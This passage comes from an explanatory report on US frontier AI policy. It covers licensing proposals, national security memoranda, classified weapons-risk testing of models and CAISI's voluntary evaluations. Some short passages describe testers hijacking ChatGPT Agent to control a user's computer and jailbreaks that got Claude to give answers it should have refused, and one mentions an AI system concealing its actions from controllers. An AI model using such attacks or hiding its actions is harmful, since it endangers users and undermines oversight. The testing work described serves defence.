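The fourth and most ambitious part would have Congress create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and issue licences. Developers near the frontier would need its permission to train and release models above one compute threshold, and training above a second, higher threshold would be illegal. The agency could raise the thresholds as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower them if existing models turned out to be dangerous. Congress would also make developers liable for harm, with criminal penalties for some violations, and create emergency powers to stop a company's work. The report also calls for the authorities to consider "urgently" whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail terms for offenders.

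The report illustrates how an agency might choose its thresholds by using the "AI breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. (Arms-control experts use "breakout" similarly, for the time a country would need to make enough material for a nuclear bomb.) The report's example aims to keep the timeline at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time.

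Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Doing that in 18 months, or about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, would require roughly 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second. About 1,100 leading AI chips of the time could do this, running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed of 10^15 operations per second. Regulators would have to stop anyone without a licence from using more chips than that for training. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third, the limit would fall to about 370 chips.

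The strictest tier in the example began at 10^25 operations, close to what GPT-4 used and a tenth of the level at which Biden's order only required companies to report to the government. Gladstone AI, which wrote the report, has stressed that all these numbers were illustrations and that the new agency would choose its own. Many readers understandably took them as proposals anyway, since the report gave no other numbers.

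The last part extends the rules abroad. The United States would try to write AI safeguards into international law, set up an International AI Agency to verify that countries comply, and work with its allies to control the supply of chips and other essential technology.

### What the president could have done without Congress

Harris and colleagues assigned the interim safeguards to the executive branch, and the licensing agency and liability rules to Congress. Relying on the executive branch for the safeguards was partly optimistic, although a president can create an observatory, a task force and contingency plans by instructing federal agencies, and the Export Control Reform Act already covers chip exports.

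Mandatory safety rules for American developers are much harder to justify under existing law. The report listed four statutes that might support them, including the Defense Production Act, but conceded that they might not apply. The Act's survey power only lets the government collect information. As a fallback, the report proposed asking laboratories to follow the rules voluntarily, which is roughly the approach of Trump's June 2026 order.

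The research programme would have needed money from Congress. A president could have begun talks on an international agency without congressional approval, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and forcing American companies to admit foreign inspectors would almost certainly also require a statute. In a shorter guide for lawmakers in June 2024, Gladstone AI (2024) asked Congress to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protections.

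### Criticisms and replies

Readers could not check the anonymous testimony. Jeremie Harris replied that many of the employees feared losing their influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly. Other evidence partly supports the report by showing that the concern was not confined to a few of Gladstone's contacts. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The same article cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. This evidence does not confirm the report's specific claims about poor security or rigged tests at unnamed companies.

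Some outsiders thought the report's tone was overheated. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats".

Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, doubted that the plan was politically possible. He told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs unless some outside shock changed its approach. The authors accepted that some of their measures were unprecedented but thought them proportionate to the danger. Mark Beall, the third author, had left Gladstone to start a political action committee, Americans for AI Safety, which launched on the day the report came out and aimed to get a law passed by the end of 2024. No such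 law passed, and the government has so far not outlawed large training runs, as Allen predicted.

Allen raised a practical objection to the proposed ban on publishing weights, asking whether open-source developers would simply move to Europe. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at the model developer Stability AI, argues more broadly in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source* (2025) that using speculative risks to justify keeping the best models behind paywalls could create a kind of "digital feudalism". The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, has also warned that proprietary control of the most advanced models could concentrate economic power, though it called the effect of open models on competition uncertain.

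Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said he and his co-authors had looked hard for an alternative to the ban. They kept it because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, and the developer can never take the weights back. Both points are correct, but they justify a ban only for models that would be dangerous without their safeguards. A threshold near GPT-4's level would have covered many models that were not dangerous even without them. Allen's objection also remains unanswered, since an American ban would not stop developers in China, who now produce the best open models, from publishing weights.

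The last major criticism is that regulation could harm innovation, a danger the report itself listed. It acknowledged that heavy regulation could strengthen foreign chip industries and so reduce American influence over the supply chain. Jeremie Harris replied that a catastrophe might shut down AI research for everyone, and with it the benefits of the technology. That is a good argument for some regulation but a weaker one for the example thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra's training compute is 94 times the 10^25 FLOP ceiling. If Congress had enacted that ceiling and the agency had never raised it, no American company could legally have trained such a model.

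The ceiling would have become less effective as training methods improved, just as Biden's threshold did. To address this, the report suggested that the agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but acknowledged that this might harm American companies and prove unworkable.

### Which proposals the government took up

Several later policies resemble parts of the plan, but there is no good evidence that the plan caused them. Biden's reporting rule came before it, and many others were proposing similar measures. The measures from the plan that the government has adopted are generally inexpensive and nonbinding.

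On preparedness and research, the Trump administration's July 2025 plan, as summarised in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, prioritises evaluations, national security assessments and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. But it also supports open-source AI. In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security was still urging the government to prepare for advanced AI risks (CNAS 2025). Third Way, a centrist think tank, argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable and systematic assessments.

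| Gladstone's proposal | Closest federal measure by December 2026 | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Observatory | CAISI, which tests models by agreement with developers | Partly |
| Mandatory interim safeguards | Biden's reporting rule, until January 2025; voluntary review since June 2026 | No |
| Interagency task force | Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Partly |
| Controls on chips and other supplies | Export controls on advanced chips; Commerce withdrew the broader AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 | Partly |
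| Warning signs and contingency plans | Assessments under the 2025 Action Plan; a risk report ordered in October 2026 | Partly |
| Safety research and standards | Research priorities in the 2025 Action Plan; CAISI's work | Partly |
| Licensing agency and liability law | Bills in Congress | No |
| Ban on the largest training runs | None | No |
| Ban on publishing powerful weights | None; the 2025 Action Plan supports open-source AI | No |
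| International AI Agency | None | No |

Developers may face limits on what they can release even without a licensing law. ARI (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, companies face some of the constraints of licensing without the published rules that a statute could provide. The report also notes that three states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks.

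### The Review Commission's call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, eight months after Gladstone published its plan, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission looked at similar dangers and proposed nearly the opposite. Congress created this bipartisan body to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. The commission's annual report recommended that Congress establish and fund a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The government would give long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Defense Department would give their supplies its highest priority rating, so that those orders are filled before other customers'.

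The idea already had supporters. In a widely read June 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would eventually take a much larger role in building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, recommended "moonshot" programmes on the same historical model.

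Gladstone and the commission both thought advanced AI could decide the balance of power between countries. In 2024, Gladstone argued that racing made a catastrophe more likely no matter who won, so the government should slow frontier AI development and seek international rules. The commission was more worried that China would develop advanced AI first. A single national project might end the race among American companies, but it would give China a strong reason to speed up.

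Congress has not created the programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House also compared to the Manhattan Project. Its purpose, however, is to use AI for scientific research at the Energy Department's laboratories, not to build AGI.

### Gladstone's 2025 report on a national project

The Harris brothers moved some way toward the commission's view in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). They spent a year and interviewed more than 100 specialists to work out how a government-backed project could succeed, but did not say that the government must start one. They argued that the government had to fix security first whether or not it started a project, because China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and the laboratories' progress might reach the Chinese military before the American one.

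The second report describes a visit to a data centre in November 2024 with former special forces operators. One operator described a way to disable the $2 billion site for about $20,000, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. The report omits the details at the operators' request, which is responsible but prevents outsiders from judging whether the attack would work. Like the first report, it relies heavily on experts whom readers cannot identify.

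The proposed strategy is to actively delay China's progress, secure American research against theft, and only then push toward a superintelligence that people can control. The Energy Department would probably oversee the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, security and nonproliferation. Most of the specialists thought the government would manage such a project's daily work badly, so private laboratories would do the building. Investors would share in the profits from any models that were safe to sell, and the government would pay for security, control and oversight.

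The second report differs greatly from the 2024 report on international rules. The first recommended safeguards in international law and an agency to verify them. In the second, Harris and Harris write that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They would accept only agreements that technology could enforce without trust, such as through tamper-proof monitoring built into chips, which they thought was still years away. Their plan to sabotage Chinese AI projects in the meantime would make even those agreements harder to reach.

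The brothers were also worried about who would command the project. They wanted several people to approve major decisions, as with nuclear weapons. They also wanted researchers to be able to speak directly to government overseers, because dozens of people had told them that laboratories' policy teams filtered what officials learned. The overseers would have the power to halt development if controlling a superintelligence looked too difficult. That would be a hard decision to make, since the same report warns that finishing second to China could have dire consequences.

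## The 2024 and 2026 security memoranda and the testing of weapons risks

Gladstone wanted Congress to set up a new agency to assess frontier models. President Biden instead divided the job among existing agencies in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which he signed on October 24, 2024. President Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026 with NSPM-11, which is mainly about getting frontier models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. NSPM-11 omits several of NSM-25's duties to test models for weapons risks.

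### How NSM-25 divided the testing

Biden made NIST's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) the government's main contact for AI developers. The institute would lead unclassified tests of new models before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and how well a model could act on its own. The Energy Department would handle nuclear risk, and other agencies would run classified tests in their own specialties. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding to the developer. All this testing depended on companies volunteering their models.

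Most tasks had a deadline, counted in days from the signing:

| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Develop fast classified tests of whether a misused model could speed up cyberattacks | February 21, 2025 |
| Energy Department, mainly NNSA | Seek to develop fast tests for nuclear and radiological risk | February 21, 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release; issue testing guidance for developers | April 22, 2025 |
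| Energy Department | Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model | April 22, 2025 |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | May 22, 2025 |
| Energy Department | Start a pilot project with facilities for those tests | July 21, 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute and Energy Department | Send the president their first annual reports on test results | July 21, 2025 |

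Every date in the table fell after Biden left office. Trump did not revoke NSM-25 along with Biden's 2023 order, so the deadlines still formally applied. The annual reports went to the president, and the memorandum did not require anyone to publish them.

The NSA's AI Security Center was about a year old when Biden gave it this task. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, had announced it in September 2023 to bring together the agency's work on AI security. Its early work was mostly defensive, such as advising organizations on how to protect their AI systems. NSM-25 also required it to find out how much a model could help attackers.

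The Energy Department received the most detailed instructions. It had to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, with regularly updated automated tests and an interface for human red-teamers. It also needed legal and technical arrangements for moving a company's model into those facilities. Once NNSA had a model at the right classification level, it had 30 days to finish an initial evaluation. Testers had to try the model more or less as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower subject). Testing after fine-tuning matters because someone who stole the model's weights could also fine-tune it.

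No single agency led the classified work on chemical and biological risk. Homeland Security would supply knowledge of the threats and help interpret results, while Energy would provide the facilities. In their roadmap, the agencies also had to consider how to keep others from mistaking the tests for weapons development. The United States has renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so government tests of whether AI can help someone make these weapons could raise suspicion abroad. This may explain why the agencies had 210 days just to write a plan, while the NSA had 120 days to be ready to test.

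On November 20, 2024, the institute announced a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to coordinate the agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the taskforce, whose members were to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. This let a standards agency draw on weapons expertise it did not have. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

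### Why some tests have to stay secret

A good test of nuclear-weapons knowledge needs an answer key and questions that separate someone who could help build a weapon from someone who has only read about one. A reader could learn from the questions and answers which problems matter and how weapon designers solved them. The marks are also sensitive, because if NNSA told a company which of its model's answers were wrong, the company or anyone who stole the results could work out that the rest were right.

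American law is unusually strict about nuclear weapons information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design and make nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment anyone produces it until the government declassifies it. In 1979 a court temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, even though the writer had no access to classified documents. By the same logic, a chatbot's answer could be restricted data even if its developer never trained it on classified information. Testers therefore need computers that can lawfully hold whatever the model produces.

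Cyber testing is secret for slightly different reasons. A realistic test may draw on software flaws that only the NSA knows about, or on methods it has seen foreign hackers use. Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models on the test questions, one of Gladstone's worries about relying on evaluations.

Companies say they can't do the nuclear testing alone. OpenAI, for example, tested its o1 model on nuclear and radiological questions without using classified information and concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. But it said that it could not assess certain steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department's help.

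The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, ran into the same obstacle during workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* reports that participants avoided it by discussing the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities instead of weapon design. They thought a malicious actor's main difficulty was getting high-quality material, not knowledge. If that is right, a model's high score on a secret design test would be less alarming than it sounds when the concern is terrorists. It would matter more when the concern is a government that already has the material.

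### NNSA's tests of Claude and the nuclear classifier

The best-documented evaluation began six months before NSM-25. In April 2024 NNSA started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The testers looked for ways that people might use the model to help develop weapons. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, and believed this was the first time anyone had put a frontier model in a top secret environment.

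The pilot was due to run through February 2025 so that NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released that model to the public in June 2024, so this was not a pre-deployment evaluation.

Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found, and outsiders don't know whether Claude gave any dangerous answers, how many questions the testers asked, or what result would have worried them. The main public product of the testing was a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of signs that a conversation might be about weapons development and not nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic, which turned it into the classifier and announced it on August 21, 2025.

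NNSA could not share secrets to test the classifier, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the classifier on them, NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic made improvements and repeated the process. The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

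Those three figures are enough to work out roughly what was in the test. All the errors were missed weapons prompts. If weapons prompts made up a share *p* of the total, then:

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would have concerned weapons and only about 81 would have been harmless. The classifier missed about 11 of the weapons prompts.

Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would still have a 44 percent chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them. In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so a 1 percent error rate would produce many false alarms. If 100 in every million such conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred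 would be correct.

Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice, but its announcement gave no error rates for real traffic.

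The published figures measure how well the classifier works. They don't show how dangerous the model is, or how much help Claude would have given a user in a conversation the classifier missed. NSM-25 required the Energy Department to give the president a fuller account, in an annual report that summarised each evaluation and recommended whether corrective action was necessary. The department also had to say whether its testing methods were adequate.

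### Public findings on chemical and biological risk

Less of the relevant science is secret in chemistry and biology, and more of the findings are public. The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the CBRN report that Biden's 2023 order required. MeriTalk reports that the office completed the 24-page report in late April 2024 and released it on June 21. The Energy Department was working on a separate, classified report about AI and nuclear threats, according to FedScoop.

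The office concluded that publicly available AI tools could make it easier for malicious people to learn how to develop and deliver chemical and biological weapons. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports that laboratory access remained an obstacle, but that the office was concerned about "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote and possibly anonymous customers. The office also thought that known weaknesses in American rules on chemical and biological security would add to the danger.

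A second group of findings concerned the developers. They took varied approaches to safety and had "inconsistent access" to experts on chemical and biological threats, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said the companies all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". The office's recommendations included:

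- keeping the most sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases that developers could use for training;
- more oversight of remote access to laboratories;
- standard test questions for language models, with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers;
- training in CBRN threats for red teams whose members pass background checks or get security clearances.

None of this was binding. The office had consulted AI laboratories, model evaluators, think tanks and the Energy Department, so its conclusions were informed judgements about where the technology was going. They were not measurements of how much help any particular model gave.

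Two years later, the developers' assessments were more worrying. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the company treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A company can assume this as a precaution, before it is certain. Still, Anthropic's assessments now focus on the more advanced danger that a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

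In February 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the model did not cross the company's higher threshold for CBRN weapons. But it warned that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", partly because the model was approaching or surpassing high scores on the tests used to do so. CAISI took part in the red-teaming for biological risk, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision about safeguards. MCNAIR wants Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments.

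### What NSPM-11 tells agencies to do

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump says that previous administrations slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy and made the government dependent on single vendors. He tells agencies to give their national security staff wide access to the best frontier models "without delay". The Defense Department and intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to revise their purchasing so they could quickly bring in new models from several companies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

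Agencies must still make sure that every system they adopt has four properties, which the memorandum defines briefly:

- **Reliability:** the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness:** it maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use.
- **Steerability:** people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives.
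- **Controllability:** people can monitor what it does and take corrective action.

AI safety researchers want much the same things, and Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on all four. But the definitions include no threshold that a system must meet. For example, a system that concealed its actions would not be controllable, but an agency would need a good way to detect the concealment. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had until October 3 to submit standard testing methods for White House review.

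Trump also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon had raised a similar concern about Anthropic earlier in the year. The rule keeps a supplier from withdrawing its product during a war, but it could also delay a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw and wants to fix it immediately.

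The data-centre tasks address the kind of weakness that the Harris brothers described in 2025. By October 3 the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA were to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. Through these voluntary partnerships, agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, run joint red-team exercises and improve the physical and cyber security of data centres. The memorandum also mentions malicious distillation, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes these measures as an attempt to harden AI systems against foreign theft and manipulation.

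Privacy advocates object to Trump's removal of earlier restrictions on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. NSM-25 came with a framework that banned certain uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25's associated guidance, but that does not necessarily allow those uses, because other laws and directives still apply and Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy. NSPM-11 also forbids censorship and unlawful surveillance, though the surveillance ban covers only what was already illegal.

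### Which testing duties survived

NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25, so the 2024 memorandum is no longer in force. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Trump also did not address it to the Secretary of Commerce, although the Commerce Department houses CAISI.

| Arrangement in 2024 | Position after June 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute as main contact and unclassified tester | Not in NSPM-11; CAISI still tests models by agreement with developers |
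| Classified cyber tests by the NSA | Continue in a new form, as the cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 |
| Nuclear evaluations within 30 days, and an annual report to the president | No public replacement |
| Roadmap and pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | No public replacement |
| Agencies share test results with the institute within 30 days | No public replacement |
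| TRAINS taskforce | NSM-25 did not create it by name, so the repeal does not abolish it |

The word "public" is necessary because NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, which may contain some of these duties.

Agencies can keep testing without an order. NNSA red-teamed Claude before Biden ordered it to do any testing, and the joint exercises in NSPM-11 could cover nuclear risk if a company and the Energy Department agreed. But the testing now depends more on NNSA's priorities and the companies' willingness to cooperate, and unless the annex says otherwise, no one is required to tell the president if it stops.

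NSPM-11 requires agencies to test whether the AI systems they use work properly and resist attack. NSM-25 was also concerned with what members of the public could do with commercially available models. Even an excellent reliability result doesn't rule out that risk, because a model that works reliably may still help someone make a weapon.

### Agencies that want AI as judges of its risks

The Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary and the NSA director all have instructions to speed up the use of AI, and their agencies also do most of the government's classified testing of it. These roles can conflict, because an official who reports that a model is too dangerous to release might delay a tool that colleagues are waiting for. The conflict is sharpest at the NSA because the hacking skill that makes a model dangerous in the wrong hands is also valuable to an agency that breaks into foreign computers.

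Even NNSA's work with Anthropic had more than one purpose. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it announced a plan to offer Claude to American intelligence agencies a week before it disclosed the tests. There is no evidence that anyone softened a finding, but outsiders can't check because the findings are secret.

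Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the regulatory work to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Defenders of the security agencies reply that nobody else has the knowledge to judge these risks. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios in 2024 that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". This argument is close to decisive for nuclear weapons, as OpenAI's comments on its own tests suggest. It is weaker for hacking, since private security firms can test much of the risk without secret intelligence, and weaker still for biology, where much of the expertise is in universities and companies. The agencies also usually have a smaller financial stake in a model's release than its developer,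 which is the most likely alternative judge.

Wanting to use a model can make an agency test it more strictly in some respects. A commander whose troops rely on a system has a strong reason to find out whether it fails under pressure or whether an enemy could tamper with it. The incentive to test for misuse by the public is much weaker, because the harm would mostly fall on other people.

The agencies' special knowledge is a good reason to let them run the tests, but not to let them alone see the results. NSM-25 partly addressed this by requiring them to share results with the AI Safety Institute, which has no military or intelligence missions. A new order could restore that rule without making secrets public. Congress could go further by requiring the agencies to send the same results to its intelligence committees, which already handle classified material.

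## CAISI: a government testing centre without legal powers

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. NSM-25 made the office the government's main unclassified tester of AI models, and the office has outlasted that memorandum. Congress has never passed a law giving CAISI power over companies, so what it learns about unreleased models depends on agreements that developers chose to sign.

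### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute started with about $10 million and a consortium that grew to more than 280 members, including the major AI laboratories, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 gave it models to test. The agreements did not depend on Biden's AI order, so they stayed in place when Trump revoked it five months later.

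In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". A week earlier, at an awards ceremony, he had described a place where companies could find out whether a model was safe, and added that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission.

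That was mostly right about the testing. But under its new mandate, CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits loss of control, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens. Lutnick also gave CAISI the more political jobs of comparing American AI with that of foreign adversaries and representing the United States abroad against what the U.S. Department of Commerce called "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Because it argues for American companies overseas, CAISI will have some trouble persuading foreigners that its comparisons are neutral.

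The AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 gave CAISI more work. The White House science office led the drafting after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, and the House Science Committee (2026) describes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* counts 17 tasks for CAISI. The plan called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to help add AI to the standards that organizations follow when computer systems fail or come under attack. Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still outlining the scope of that last task in May 2026 in *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides, and NIST published recommended practices for incidents during AI training and testing that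 autumn. The plan was a policy statement, so it gave CAISI no legal powers or appropriation.

After Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence", NIST changed the centre's name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What the agreements give the government

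On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI could now test models from five leading American developers, though the announcement did not include Meta or Amazon.

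NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate a model before release, test it again afterwards, and do joint research with the developer. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified facilities. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model can do once someone has defeated its safeguards. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

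The agreements don't give the government a right to block a release. The announcement refers only to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can release a model without acting on CAISI's findings. The agreements also don't require anyone to publish evaluation results. The Congressional Research Service made the same point about the 2024 agreements, and CAISI has published very few of its 40-odd evaluations.

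The announcement disappeared from the government's website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found on May 11 that the link to the announcement led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. The deletion doesn't cancel the agreements, but it removed one of the few official descriptions of what the companies had agreed to, and no statute sets out CAISI's role.

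Voluntary testing can still make products safer. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's testers found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker remotely control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

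Voluntary testing worked about as well here as it can, partly because OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate. The flaws threatened its own customers and were quick to fix. The agreements protect much less when a model's danger comes from a capability the developer wants to sell, such as exceptional skill at finding software flaws, and the only sure remedy is to delay the release.

### How an evaluation runs

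The details vary with the model and the risk, but a typical test of hacking or software skills goes like this:

1. The evaluators get access. For an unreleased commercial model, the developer usually keeps the weights and lets CAISI send it requests. For an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, so CAISI doesn't need the developer's permission.
2. They choose the tasks. Public task sets make results easy to compare, but a model may have seen the answers in training. Private ones avoid that problem at the cost of being harder for outsiders to check.
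3. They connect the model to tools. A chatbot that can only write text can't attack a network, so the evaluators use a program that passes its commands to a real computer and returns the output. Poor tools can make a dangerous model look harmless.
4. They run other models on the same tasks with the same tools. A score of 40 percent means little until someone knows what last year's models scored.
5. They score the results. In many hacking tasks the model has to find a hidden string of text, so a computer can mark the answer. Biology answers often need an expert.
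6. They send the findings to the developer, who decides what to change, and sometimes they publish a report.

Small choices in these steps can move the score a lot. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time on one attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts 65 percent of the time. The ten-attempt score is often more relevant to security because an attacker can usually try more than once, while the single-attempt score is more useful to a business that needs the right answer first time. Both are legitimate, but a reader who compares one report's single-attempt score with another's ten-attempt score will badly misjudge the models.

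### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The most detailed government reports on tests of American models before their release still date from late 2024. The US institute and its British counterpart, then also called the AI Safety Institute, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards.

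The American team tested hacking with 40 public challenges from competitions in which players break into practice systems. Claude solved 32.5 percent of them, and the best comparison model solved 35 percent. A month later, o1 solved 45 percent, including three cryptography challenges that no other tested model had completed. The British team used its own challenges, sorted by difficulty. Claude's success rate was 36 percent at the level the team called "cybersecurity apprentice", compared with 29 percent for the best comparison model.

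In the safeguards test, both teams tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude and in most cases got answers the model should have refused to give. The institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' systems.

Neither company had to cancel a launch. The scores are trivial by 2026 standards, but the reports set a useful example by listing the tasks used, giving other models' results and explaining what the tests could not establish. The institutes also said that their findings were preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

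### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's best-known public work since then is about China. In September 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose model weights anyone can download, with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
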